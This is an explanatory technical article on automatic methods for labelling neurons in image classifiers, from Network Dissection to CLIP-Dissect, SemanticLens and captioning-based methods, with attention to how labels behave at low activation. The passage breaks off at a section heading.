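# Naming what neurons respond to with text and vision-language models, and how the names hold up at low activation

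## Neurons, activations and the steps of labelling

Automatic neuron labelling techniques describe a unit inside a neural network in a few words, such as "spider web" or "bathroom". A network that classifies images contains thousands of units. Each returns numbers for every image, and nobody decided in advance what any of them should respond to. To label a unit, researchers run a large collection of images through the network, see which images produce the largest numbers in that unit, and look for words that fit those images. At first people did this by eye. Programs took over much of the work from 2017, and most current ones find the words using a second model trained on images and text together.

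A label made this way is based on a small part of the unit's behaviour. A unit that responds most strongly to spider webs also has lower activations for thousands of other images, and how much can be inferred about those from the label is an open question. The unit might respond to something different when its activation is low. It might behave the same way throughout, but the label might be too crude to predict the weak responses. Or activations near zero might not correspond to any concept. Writers on the subject often conflate these claims, though each needs its own evidence.

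### What counts as a neuron

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and then over the output of earlier layers. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its activation map, with one number per position. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which picks labels from a word list, follows the usual convention of treating the whole grid, or channel, as one neuron. By this convention, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier used in many of these studies, has 512 neurons, each producing a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

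A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It then revises the vectors layer by layer, updating each one using information from the others rather than sliding filters over the image. A neuron here is one coordinate of those vectors at a chosen layer, or one hidden unit in the small network that every layer applies to each vector. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives each neuron a 14 by 14 grid of values, usually with one more value for an extra vector that gathers information for the final classification. Because there is again a grid, labelling can proceed much as before.

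Neurons of both kinds can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to pull such mixtures apart. It is an auxiliary network that takes the vector x of a model's activations and rewrites it as a longer vector f, in which most entries are zero, before rebuilding x from f. In the simplest version

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the squared error between x and x̂ small while adding a penalty on the sum of the entries of f. The penalty keeps most entries at zero for any given input. Each entry of f is a sparse-autoencoder feature, and Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, list these features beside ordinary neurons as things to explain. "Neuron" covers them from here on.

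Ranking whole images requires one number per image, but a grid has many. Oikarinen and Weng take the mean over all positions, but use the maximum for one comparison on early layers. The two methods can rank images differently. For example, one image might produce 10 at a single position of a 7 by 7 grid and zero elsewhere, while another produces 1 everywhere. The maximum ranks the first image higher (10 against 1), and the mean ranks the second higher (1 against about 0.2). Averaging therefore favours whatever fills the picture, and a neuron that responds strongly to a small object can appear to respond weakly.

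### From images to a tested label

Labelling methods use quite different techniques but follow the same four steps. The first is to choose images by activation. The method runs a probing set of images through the network, records the neuron's response to each one, and keeps the top-activating images or gives them most of the weight. If the probing set contains no spider webs, none can appear among those images, even if the neuron responds specifically to spider webs.

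The next step is to produce candidate labels. Some methods use a concept set, a fixed list of words or phrases supplied in advance, and cannot choose a label outside it. Others give a language model the images, or captions of them, and have it write the candidates. Both approaches introduce a text prior, a set of assumptions about which labels are possible or likely, before any label is compared with the neuron's behaviour.

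The method then scores how well the candidates fit and selects one. The final step is to test the selected label, preferably on evidence not used to choose it. In practice, many tests show people the top-activating images again and ask whether the label suits them. Oikarinen and colleagues object that such a test omits the neuron's lower activations and does not measure whether other images that match the label activate the neuron.

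### Models that connect images with words

Two types of model do most of the matching between pictures and text. An image-text embedding model places both in one vector space. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) after training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. The score between an image vector u and a text vector v is their cosine similarity,

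cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, CLIP scales every vector to length one, so the plain product u · v already equals the cosine.

During training, CLIP takes a batch of N images and their N texts and computes all N × N similarities. It learns to find the right text for each image and the right image for each text, which raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the rest. SigLIP, a later model with the same two-encoder design, scores each pair separately as a match or a mismatch. After training, a user can embed any list of words and find which is closest to a new image without training a classifier for those words, which makes these models well suited to neuron labelling. However, they only rank the texts they are given, so one text always ranks first,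 even if none of them fits.

Generative vision-language models take images as input and write text about them. In a common design, an image encoder produces a sequence of vectors, a small connecting network converts these into the format a language model accepts, and the language model writes a description one word or word-fragment at a time. The output is not limited to a list, so a label can be a phrase such as "vertical rails on a fire escape". The text prior is now in the language model, where it is harder to inspect than in a list.

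### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced what was probably the first automatic method for labelling vision neurons. Usable text and vision-language models did not yet exist, so the method relied on outlines that people had already drawn in images. Its probing set, Broden, merges five annotated collections and covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the annotation is pixel-level, so a concept such as "lamp" has a mask that marks exactly which pixels of each image belong to a lamp. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

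The method collects a neuron's values at every position in every image and finds the threshold T that only the top 0.5% exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the annotation by interpolation and marks the pixels where the value reaches T. Call the marked pixels M, and the pixels of a concept C. The score is intersection over union, with both counts summed over the images:

IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|.

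A score of 1 would mean the neuron picks out the concept perfectly. Network Dissection accepts a concept when the score exceeds 0.04 and uses the highest-scoring one as the label.

That cut-off is lenient. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 400, and the two share 20, the score is 20/480, or just under 0.042. The concept passes even though four-fifths of the marked pixels lie outside it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. It is low partly because M covers only about 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers 5% of them could score no more than 0.1 even if every marked pixel lay on it. Bau and colleagues also report that other cut-offs change how many neurons count as detectors but leave the order of the networks stable. This is a fair defence of using the cut-off to compare networks,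 which was their main purpose, but a much weaker defence of any particular label.

Bau and colleagues' test with human raters is a better guide to label quality. Raters saw 15 images with a neuron's most strongly activating regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. They saw no examples from the rest of the activation range. The figures cover only neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, for which raters had already endorsed a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer they accepted 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden having few low-level colours and textures.

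Another experiment by Bau and colleagues helps show whether it makes sense to name single neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which blends the neurons together but preserves all the information they carry. The number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%, so concepts line up with individual neurons more than with random directions. The network may still not use a neuron for the concept it matches. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that overlap cannot show how removing the neuron would change the network's output.

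In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the masks and the 0.5% threshold but replaced the single word with a formula built from AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their program builds formulas one term at a time and keeps the ten with the highest intersection over union at each step. The mean intersection over union rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten terms. A neuron that Network Dissection had labelled "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields.

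Both methods had an obvious weakness in that they needed masks. *CoSy* (2024) and others could apply Network Dissection only to images that people had annotated pixel by pixel. A small line of work still uses this approach with machine-made masks. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use a segmentation model that outlines whatever a user names, and on a ResNet-18 their explanations score about as well as those from human annotation. Most current methods no longer use masks.

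Both early methods also discard everything below T. They reduce the activation map to marked and unmarked pixels, so they treat a value just under the threshold the same as zero. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, call the high threshold arbitrary and argue that it gives only a partial view of the neuron.

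### What "low activation" can mean

In a layer that ends with a ReLU, many of a neuron's values are usually exactly zero. Most of the rest are small and positive, with a long tail up to the few high values used to choose the label. No natural gap separates low values from high ones, so each study has to choose its own threshold.

One way to define low activation is to count everything outside a top percentile, as Network Dissection's threshold implies. A cutoff at some share of the neuron's maximum is easy to state but depends on a single extreme input. The mean could also be the cutoff, but a large number of zeros lowers it. La Rosa and colleagues instead sort the non-zero values into five clusters and treat the lowest clusters as low activation. In a side experiment, they took bottom quantiles, again starting just above zero.

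These definitions can give very different results. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have a million recorded values, half of them zero and the other half exponentially distributed with a mean of 1.

| Definition of "low" | Cut-off | Share of all values that count as low |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the top 0.5% | 4.6 | 99.5% |
| Below a tenth of the maximum | about 1.4 | about 87% |
| Below the mean | 0.5 | about 70% |
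| Lowest of five clusters of non-zero values | 0.6 | about 23%, with zeros excluded |

A value of 2 is low under only the first definition. Studies also differ in what they count as low, so a finding about low activation is hard to interpret without its cut-off. When Oikarinen and Weng looked past the very top images, they sampled from the top 1% and top 5% of "most highly activating" images, but most of that range would count as low under a 0.5% cut-off.

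In layers without a ReLU, activations can be negative, so the images ranked lowest by activation are those with the most negative responses, which may still be strong. If the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, a value of −3 changes the result as much as +3 does, in the opposite direction, while a value near zero hardly changes it.

Results from La Rosa and colleagues fit this reading. Their search for labels often returns generic ones, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and it returns the same kind for every cluster of an untrained network. They call these default labels. In ResNet-18, whose values pass through a ReLU, 93% of the lowest clusters in a random sample of 128 neurons got a default label. In DenseNet161, where the layer they studied has no ReLU, the lowest cluster holds the most negative values, and only 5% of those clusters got a default label. The middle cluster, which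 contains the values near zero, got one 95% of the time. In layers without a ReLU, a weak activation therefore has to mean one close to zero, and a method that takes the smallest values will select strong negative responses by mistake.

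## Choosing a label from a word list with an image-text embedding

CLIP can score how well any word fits any picture, which removed the need for Network Dissection's hand-drawn masks. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP to build CLIP-Dissect in 2022, and later comparisons such as *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) still include it. The method takes a network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, and needs no training. On one graphics card, it labelled the neurons of five ResNet-50 layers in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

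### CLIP-Dissect step by step

The first step does not involve the network under study. CLIP turns each probing image i into a vector I_i and each word t into a vector T_t, and CLIP-Dissect stores every product

P[i, t] = I_i · T_t

in a matrix with one row per image and one column per word. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, reused the original set-up of 20,000 common English words and 113,305 images to study vision transformers. At that size, P holds more than two billion numbers. It depends only on the images and the words, so one matrix serves for every neuron.

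Next, the network processes the same images, and CLIP-Dissect averages neuron k's grid of values for each image. These averages form the neuron's activation vector q_k, with one entry for each row of P.

A column of P is also a list with one number per image, so a similarity function can compare it with q_k. CLIP-Dissect does this for every column and uses the word with the highest score as the label. The simplest similarity function is the cosine,

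cos(t, k) = (P_t · q_k) / (‖P_t‖ ‖q_k‖),

where P_t is the column for word t. Every image contributes to this sum, and most images activate a neuron only weakly. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on 100 images and 0.3 on another 9,900, and a word's CLIP similarity is 0.30 for the first group and 0.20 for the rest. The strong images add 150 to the product P_t · q_k, and the weak ones add 594. Small differences in CLIP's scores for thousands of barely relevant images can then decide the label. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that this is why cosine did badly in their tests.

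WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) drops the weak images. It compares how probable a word is for the neuron's top-activating images, B_k, with how probable the word is in general:

WPMI(t, k) = log p(t | B_k) − λ log p(t).

For the first term, CLIP acts as a classifier over the whole word list. The probability of word t for image x is

p(t | x) = exp(a P[x, t]) / Σ_s exp(a P[x, s]),

where s runs over all the words, so the probabilities for one image add up to 1. The constant a controls how far the best words stand out from the rest. Multiplying p(t | x) over the images in B_k gives p(t | B_k), and λ sets the strength of the second term.

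A product like this is sensitive to single images. If one image in B_k does not fit the word at all, its near-zero probability drags the whole product down. Nobody knows in advance how many images belong in B_k either, and the right number may differ between neurons. SoftWPMI therefore gives each image a probability m_k(x) of belonging to the set:

SoftWPMI(t, k) = log ∏_x [1 + m_k(x)(p(t | x) − 1)] − λ log p(t).

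The bracket averages two cases. With probability m_k(x), the image belongs to the set and contributes p(t | x). Otherwise it contributes 1, which leaves the product unchanged. Multiplying these averages assumes that each image belongs to the set independently of the others. When every m_k(x) is 0 or 1, SoftWPMI reduces to WPMI.

### The two text priors

CLIP-Dissect has two text priors, the word list and p(t), a term for how common a concept is. Oikarinen and Weng estimate p(t) from the network, not from word frequency in English. They average the product over every neuron in the layer, using each neuron's own top images. A word that fits the top images of many neurons gets a high p(t), which lowers its score for all of them. This helps against vague words that CLIP matches to almost any photograph.

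CLIP-Dissect's penalty also makes a neuron's label depend on the other neurons in its layer. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, assigned the label "dog" to 146 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50. In such a layer, "dog" would carry a large penalty under CLIP-Dissect, so a narrower or simply odder word might score higher even for a neuron that responds to dogs in general.

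### A worked example

Suppose the probing set has three images, with membership probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the candidate labels are "dog" and "animal". The label probabilities below are invented to keep the arithmetic short. In the real method, each image's probabilities add up to 1 across the whole word list, so "dog" and "animal" could not have 0.6 and 0.5 for the same image.

| Image | Membership | p("dog") | Factor for "dog" | p("animal") | Factor for "animal" |
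|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Product | | | 0.349 | | 0.314 |

The first factor for "dog" is 1 + 0.9 × (0.6 − 1) = 0.64, and the same formula gives the other factors. "Dog" has the highest score before the prior term is applied.

The third image can hardly change this result because its membership of 0.1 keeps its factor between 0.9 and 1, whereas the first image's factor can fall as low as 0.1. Even if CLIP gave "dog" a probability of 0 for the third image and "animal" a probability of 1, the products would be 0.346 for "dog" and 0.330 for "animal", so "dog" would still be chosen.

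The prior term can easily change which label is chosen. The product for "dog" is about 11% larger than the product for "animal", so with λ = 1 the label becomes "animal" if p("dog") is more than about 11% larger than p("animal").

### How much weight weak images get in practice

The settings Oikarinen and Weng use completely exclude images that activate the neuron weakly. They rank the images by activation and give the top one a membership of 0.998. Membership falls linearly to 0.97 for the hundredth image and is 0 for the rest. A membership of 0 gives a factor of exactly 1, so more than 99.9% of the 113,305 probing images have no effect on how well a word fits the neuron.

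Within the top 100, an image's membership value depends only on its rank. The top image gets 0.998 whether its activation is 50 or 0.5, and however far below it the second image is. Membership could also be computed from the activation values, for example with a scaled sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), but Oikarinen and Weng found that ranks worked best.

The drop from 0.998 to 0.97 matters a good deal when the word list is long. The paper's value for a is 10. Suppose the best word has a CLIP similarity of 0.30 with an image and the other 20,000 words are all near 0.20. The best word's probability is then about 0.00014. For the top image, this raises the factor by about 7%, from 0.002 (the value for a word with probability 0) to 0.00214. For the hundredth image, it raises the factor from 0.03 by about 0.4%. The top image therefore has roughly fifteen times as much influence as the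 hundredth, so the label depends mostly on an even smaller part of the activation range than the top 100 images cover.

### The final-layer test of 2022

Training ties each neuron in a classifier's final layer to one class, which gives it a correct name to check a label against, unlike a hidden neuron. Oikarinen and Weng therefore tested CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 final-layer neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

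They measured success in two ways. When the word list consisted of the 1,000 class names, they counted how often the method picked exactly the right one. When it consisted of 20,000 common words, an exact match was often impossible, so they turned the label and the true class name into vectors with a separate text encoder and took the cosine. These are the results with the ImageNet validation images as the probing set:

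| Similarity function | Activations used | Exact name, from 1,000 class names | Similarity to true name, from 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | All values | 15.9% | 0.28 |
| Rank reorder | Top 5% of images | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| WPMI | Top 28 images, equally | 87.0% | 0.53 |
| SoftWPMI | Top 100 images, by rank | 95.0% | 0.53 |

Rank reorder rearranges the neuron's activations to match CLIP's ranking of the images for a word, then measures how far the rearranged values are from the original ones. Rank reorder and the two WPMI functions use only the top of the neuron's activation range, and all three perform much better than cosine similarity.

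This test cannot show that weak activations contain nothing worth naming. Each final-layer neuron has one class to detect, and the validation set has only 50 images of each class, so nearly all the images below the top show something else. Ignoring them is right for these neurons, but hidden neurons have no assigned class. Oikarinen and Weng also used the test to choose settings for at least one method, WPMI, picking its 28 images and the values of a and λ because they gave the best results on ResNet-50's final layer.

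CLIP-Dissect with SoftWPMI also outperformed the older Network Dissection on Broden, the dataset Network Dissection relies on. Both methods labelled the final layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier using Broden's images and concepts, and Oikarinen and Weng scored the 267 neurons whose class name appears in Broden. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of them without using Broden's annotations, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, which did use them.

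### What the word list contributes

In the same test, the labels' similarity to the true class name depended heavily on the word list. With SoftWPMI and the validation images, it was 0.42 for a list of 3,000 common words, 0.47 for 10,000 and 0.53 for 20,000. With the ImageNet class names as the list, it was 0.97. The neurons, images, CLIP and similarity function were the same each time, so the gap between 0.53 and 0.97 comes entirely from the list.

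Part of the reason is that the 20,000 entries are single words, while many class names are not. No single word fits the "sea lion" neuron exactly, and a reasonable substitute such as "seal" would score lower because it isn't the exact name. A long general list also contains more wrong words that might score well by chance. The two averages don't show how much each cause contributes. The 0.53 also doesn't mean that 53% of the labels were right.

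The 0.97 figure shows only that CLIP can usually find a correct name among 1,000 when the list is known to include one. For a hidden neuron, nobody knows whether the list contains a good name.

When probing the same final layer with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that includes no dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons and the correct species to 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A mask-based method could not find these labels, because a concept that appears in no image has an overlap of zero.

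It works because CLIP-Dissect only compares words with one another. The dolphins don't have to look much like herons, as long as "heron" fits them better than it fits the other neurons' images. That can be enough to recover a true name for a final-layer neuron, but for a hidden neuron the same process could produce a specific label for something that appears in none of the images, and there is no class name to check it against.

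One advantage of the method is that its word list is easy to change. Oikarinen and Weng tried two-word labels by combining the 100 best single words for each neuron, but the search was slow and the results were inconsistent. They also warned that CLIP-Dissect may fail on specialised images, such as astronomical ones, where CLIP is weak. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) applies the same three steps and SoftWPMI to mammograms, with a concept set made for that field.

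### SemanticLens: averaging the top images

SemanticLens, a method by Dreyer and colleagues, also starts from a neuron's top-activating images, usually 30. Before using CLIP, it crops each image to remove the parts the neuron does not respond to. A technique called Concept Relevance Propagation traces the neuron's response back to the pixels, and SemanticLens removes regions whose contribution is under 1% of the highest. Vision transformers did not yet have a version of this technique, so for those models Dreyer and colleagues enlarge the neuron's grid of activations and use it to guide the cropping.

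A model such as CLIP then embeds each crop, and SemanticLens takes the plain average:

v_k = (1/n) Σ_x I(x),

where n is the number of crops and I(x) is the embedding of crop x. This one vector represents the neuron. The average reduces the influence of backgrounds that appear in only a few of the pictures. To choose a label, SemanticLens computes

s(t, k) = cos(v_k, T_t) − cos(v_k, T_empty)

for every word in the concept set and takes the highest. T_empty is the embedding of a prompt such as "an image of" with no word filled in. Its similarity is the same for all the words, so subtracting it cannot change which word comes first. It gives a baseline for deciding whether the best word is good enough to keep.

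SemanticLens uses the activation values only to choose the images. It then weights the first image the same as the thirtieth and ignores the rest. Dreyer and colleagues varied the number of images from 5 to 50. In ResNets, labels improved up to about 20 images and then levelled off. In VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers, labels got steadily worse with more images when the ranking used each neuron's maximum value. Ranking by the mean mostly prevented this.

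Dreyer and colleagues suggest that VGG neurons are harder to interpret, so adding more images blurs the average. They propose weighting the images, much as SoftWPMI does. The fiftieth image is still near the top of the activation range, so for some networks the images' common theme may weaken well before activations become low.

Their comparison with CLIP-Dissect used a text-to-image generator to make 40 images for each candidate word. A label scored 1 if its images activated the neuron more than those of any other word on the list, and 0 if they activated it least. Each method labelled 200 neurons in each of five ImageNet classifiers. Both used 30 top images instead of CLIP-Dissect's usual 100.

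Neither SemanticLens nor CLIP-Dissect was better overall. With a list of everyday objects and their parts, SemanticLens scored higher in four of the five networks. Dreyer and colleagues think the cropping may explain this. With Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect scored higher in all five. With ImageNet class names, SemanticLens scored higher in both ResNets (0.75 against 0.71 in one) and lower in all three VGG networks.

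The phrasing around each candidate word also affected the score. With the embedding model that worked best for SemanticLens, placing the word in a phrase such as "a photograph of a ..." raised the method's average score from 0.50 to 0.54, a gain about as large as the difference between the two methods on ResNet.

### Discover-then-Name: matching a direction to a word

If the network under study is CLIP, a label can be chosen without using images. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the image embeddings of a CLIP ResNet-50. The autoencoder rebuilds its input as x̂ = Vf + c, where each feature has its own column in V. It adds that column to the rebuilt embedding in proportion to the feature's activation.

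The column therefore lies in CLIP's embedding space, where words have vectors too. Rao and colleagues give feature j the word

label(j) = the t with the highest cos(V_j, T_t),

where V_j is the feature's column, and choose from 20,000 common English words. If feature j were the only active one, the rebuilt embedding would point along V_j (leaving aside the constant c, which their version does not have). Naming the feature is then like using CLIP to name an image that contains nothing else.

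This step doesn't use activation values, although they shaped V during training. A feature adds the same direction at an activation of 0.1 as at 10, only less of it, so its name is the same at every strength. This doesn't solve the problem of low activation, because the column describes only what the feature adds to the output, not which images activate it. A feature whose column is close to "bridge" could still respond weakly to fences and ladders.

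Rao and colleagues surveyed 22 people to check the names. Participants saw the top images for 15 autoencoder features and for 9 ordinary CLIP neurons labelled by CLIP-Dissect, then rated whether the images had a common theme and whether the name fitted it. The autoencoder features got better ratings on both questions. Features whose columns were far from any word tended to have less coherent images. Participants saw only top images, so the survey did not test the names at lower activations.

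Some of the poor names came from the word list. Two features were named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature got the more specific name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the same features were named "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of those kinds. A reader who saw only those names would probably take the features for city detectors.

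The method also assumes that the autoencoder's columns lie close to the matching text vectors, which is not guaranteed. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a simple blond-hair classifier built on CLIP embeddings. Names from a standard autoencoder identified the concepts that mattered to the classifier much less successfully than names from an autoencoder trained to represent images and text together. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a validation step to Rao and colleagues' naming method and reports 140 valid concepts for the autoencoder it uses as its main example.

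*Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a version of CLIP whose own features are sparse and respond to both text and images. It then runs 98,619 words through the model and names each feature after the words that activate it most. For most features, the top words and top images matched well. One "British" feature responded to pictures of currency, buildings and food, while its top words were mostly names of cities.

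### Text2Concept: mapping another network into CLIP space

Most networks have features that cannot be compared with text directly. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, bridge the gap with a single linear layer. They pass the ImageNet training images through both the other network and CLIP's image encoder, which gives pairs of vectors for the same pictures. They then fit a matrix W and a vector b so that

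W h(x) + b ≈ I(x),

where h(x) is the other network's feature vector for image x and I(x) is CLIP's. After this, W h(x) + b can take the place of a CLIP image vector, and its cosine with any text shows how strongly the network's features suggest that text. Mapping the text into the other network's space is also possible, but Moayeri and colleagues found that it worked less well.

The mapping worked well for such a simple layer. Vision transformers trained without labels could sort ImageNet pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, using only category names in CLIP space. In another test, Moayeri and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to score images for 28 attributes and trained a linear classifier on the scores. The classifier reached 93.8% accuracy on a ten-class dataset, close to the 94.5% for one using the true attributes.

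These tests concern a network's whole feature vector and do not name individual neurons. Unlike CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens, Text2Concept does not discard weak responses, because every neuron's activation enters W h(x) in proportion to its size for every image. Column j of W gives the direction in which neuron j moves the predicted CLIP vector, so one could name the neuron with the word nearest to that direction, much as Rao and colleagues do with V. But W is fitted to all the neurons jointly. If two neurons usually respond together, their contribution can be divided between their columns in many ways without changing the prediction, so a single column is weak evidence about a single neuron.

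A longer version, *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), also translates vectors into words. It maps a classifier's vector for each ImageNet class into CLIP space and has a language model write text to match. In over 92% of cases across three networks, the text appeared to describe the right class. Like CLIP-Dissect's final-layer test, this tests directions whose names are already known.

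### Leaving neurons unlabelled

To avoid giving a neuron a word that doesn't fit, the usual remedy is to leave it unlabeled when its best similarity is below a threshold.

Oikarinen and Weng used human ratings to set their SoftWPMI cut-off. Two people rated the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons against the ten top-activating images, giving 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a poor one. The ratings averaged 0.655. They then chose 0.16, the lowest cut-off at which the neurons above it averaged at least 0.75. Neurons at or below it averaged 0.53, so higher scores went with better labels, but many labels under the cut-off were still partly right. About 70% of neurons in their ResNet-18 and 78% in their ResNet-50 scored above the cut-off.

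A score of 0.16 is a low threshold. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, it means the word's product for this neuron is about 17% higher than its average across the layer. The score is relative to the other neurons, so the same value can mean different things in different layers.

The score also changes with the images and words, so Dorszewski and colleagues replaced the fixed cut-off with the mean score of each layer. In four vision transformers, this left an average of 309 to 331 labelled neurons out of 768 per layer. The rule works well for their aim of comparing layers and models on similar numbers of neurons. It cannot show how many neurons have a good label, because some will always score above the mean, even in a layer where every label is wrong.

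Only 1,450 of the 20,000 words remained as labels in their study. Most were plausible, such as "turquoise", "woven" and "telescope", but "slashdot", "firefox" and "aaa" also remained. A similarity threshold does not remove a strange word that scores clearly higher than the other words.

Another check is to repeat the labeling on different data. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) runs CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on 100 random resamples and uses a count threshold of 95 to decide which concepts to report. Resampling can expose a label that depends on a few images, but a label can be stable and still wrong if CLIP makes the same mistake on every sample.

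Methods that work with cosines apply the threshold to the cosine itself. When Rao and colleagues compared their feature names with a dataset of labelled scene attributes, they dropped features whose column was too far from the assigned word. Dreyer and colleagues require the best word to beat the empty prompt by 0.025 in one analysis and 0.01 in another.

Dreyer and colleagues also examined which neurons such a rule leaves unlabelled. They labelled neurons that a ResNet-50 uses to recognise oxen, using a list of words about topics such as horns, fur and farm work. For some neurons, nothing on the list matched better than the empty prompt. The researchers inspected the images and found that one of these neurons responded to palm trees, another to watermarks and a third to Indian people, all of which often appear in the ox photographs. These neurons had clear themes but went unlabelled because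 the list didn't include those themes.

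## Writing labels with captioning and chat models, for single neurons and for clusters

A model that writes its own labels can use "palm tree" or "watermark" even if nobody put those words on a list, but it still tends to write the kinds of description it learned in training.

### From a trained captioner to ready-made models

Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN in 2022, using a captioning model built to label neurons. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Crowdworkers wrote descriptions for 20,000 neurons from selected networks, and the captioner was trained to imitate those descriptions. To label a new neuron, MILAN takes the neuron's 15 top-activating images, with the regions that activate it, and searches for the description with the highest WPMI, the kind of score that CLIP-Dissect uses for single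 words. It searches once and does not test the resulting description on the neuron.

The human descriptions were a weak standard. Bai and colleagues found that labeling every neuron "depictions" matched the human descriptions better than any method's labels did. They suspect the annotators disagreed so much that a generic word matched best overall. A captioner trained on such data would also need new annotations for each new field, such as medical imaging.

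Bai and colleagues' own method, Describe-and-Dissect, avoids this training by chaining three existing models. It first adds crops of the most active regions to the probing set and picks the images and crops with the highest mean activation. BLIP, a captioning model, describes each one separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, writes five candidate labels that summarise what most of the captions have in common. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, then makes ten images for each candidate, and the network under study processes all 50.

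GPT-3.5 Turbo receives only BLIP's captions, not the images. If a neuron responds to woven surfaces and the captions read "a cat in a basket" and "a loaf of bread on a table", a summary of those captions is unlikely to mention weaving.

To choose among the candidates, Describe-and-Dissect ranks the 50 generated images by the neuron's activation. It takes each candidate's five best-ranked images and averages the squares of their ranks. The candidate with the lowest average comes first, and the score is

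score = (5 − place) × E,

where E is the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's images and the neuron's original top-activating images. The neuron's response and CLIP's judgement therefore both affect the choice. For example, "swimming shark" might have images at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and "blue water" at ranks 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The averages are 20.6 and 56.4, so if these are the two best candidates, their first factors are 4 and 3. If E is 0.60 for the shark and 0.85 for the water, the scores are 2.40 and 2.55. "Blue water" wins although its images activate the neuron less.

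Human raters scored the labels written by Describe-and-Dissect higher than those from three earlier methods. Three people rated the labels for each of 1,000 neurons from two networks on a scale from 1 to 5. For the ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67, MILAN 3.21 and Network Dissection 3.14. Raters picked the Describe-and-Dissect label as the best of the four 51% of the time. They saw only each neuron's ten top-activating images.

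Most of that quality comes from the captions and the summary. In a smaller test, GPT-3.5 Turbo's first candidate, used without generating any images, had an average rating of 3.84, compared with 3.97 for the full method.

Such labels can mislead, as in this example from a satellite-image classifier. Bai and colleagues labelled a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise ten types of land cover, using a probing set that mixed satellite images with ordinary photographs. About 42% of the layer's neurons got the label "fishing". Removing them all changed neither the overall accuracy of 95.26% nor the accuracy on any of the ten classes. Removing the 30% labelled "pink" or "purple" cut overall accuracy to 24.33%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task. These neurons probably respond little to satellite images, so "fishing" describes only the ordinary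 photographs that happened to activate them.

In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) gave images rather than captions to GPT-4V, an early chat model that accepts images. GPT-4V tended to refuse when the images had no obvious theme, so their method takes the images above an activation threshold and selects a fixed number of them, choosing the set whose two most distant members are as close as possible in CLIP's space. It then shrinks these images, arranges them in a grid and asks for the common concept. The prompt includes examples of bad answers, which somewhat reduced vague replies.

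This filter can discard an image that activates the neuron strongly if the image's CLIP embedding is far from the others. For a polysemantic neuron, the label will then describe the group of images with the most similar CLIP embeddings, which may not be the group with the highest activations.

### Showing the model where the neuron responds

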